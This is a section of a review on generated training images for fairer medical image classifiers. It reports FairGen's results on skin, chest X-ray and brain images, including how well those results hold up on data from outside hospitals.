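### Generated training images

Artificial images can fill gaps in the training data where real patients are scarce. FairGen, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to medical images. It shows the generator more examples of rare combinations of group and disease, encourages it to keep different classes distinct, and trains it on doctors' choices between pairs of images. The doctors chose the image that showed the disease better, which was not always the more realistic one. The classifier then trains on both real and generated images, with extra weight on groups where its accuracy is low.

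On skin images, the demographic-parity gap between light, medium and dark skin fell from 18.22 to 4.51, and the equal-opportunity gap fell from 7.56 to 2.70. Images from Stable Diffusion without these changes widened both gaps, to 25.04 and 8.19, so extra images can make fairness worse if the generator copies the imbalance in its own training data. On chest X-rays, the gaps were already small. FairGen raised AUROC for men from 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.76 for women under unmodified Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues report that the gap narrowed mainly because the worse-served group improved.

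All of those figures come from test data with the same sources as the training data. Li and colleagues also tested on three outside collections, including the Boston X-rays, and report competitive accuracy but no consistent lead on every fairness measure. The outside brain-scan test used a different task, predicting age group instead of dementia, because suitable public data were scarce. The expert review is another reason for caution about brain images. Asked which of two images better showed the disease, reviewers preferred the generated image to the original in 85% of skin pairs and 55% of X-ray pairs, but only 25% of brain pairs.

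Still, generated images have the best claim to improving fairness at a second hospital in work by more than one research team. In both *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* and the work of Ibrahim and colleagues, they led to smaller gaps and higher AUROC when models moved from Stanford to another US collection. The gap between the sexes shrank by almost half in the first but by only 6% to 13% in the second. The two teams used different generators, fairness measures and test hospitals, so the likely size of the gain at another hospital is very uncertain.
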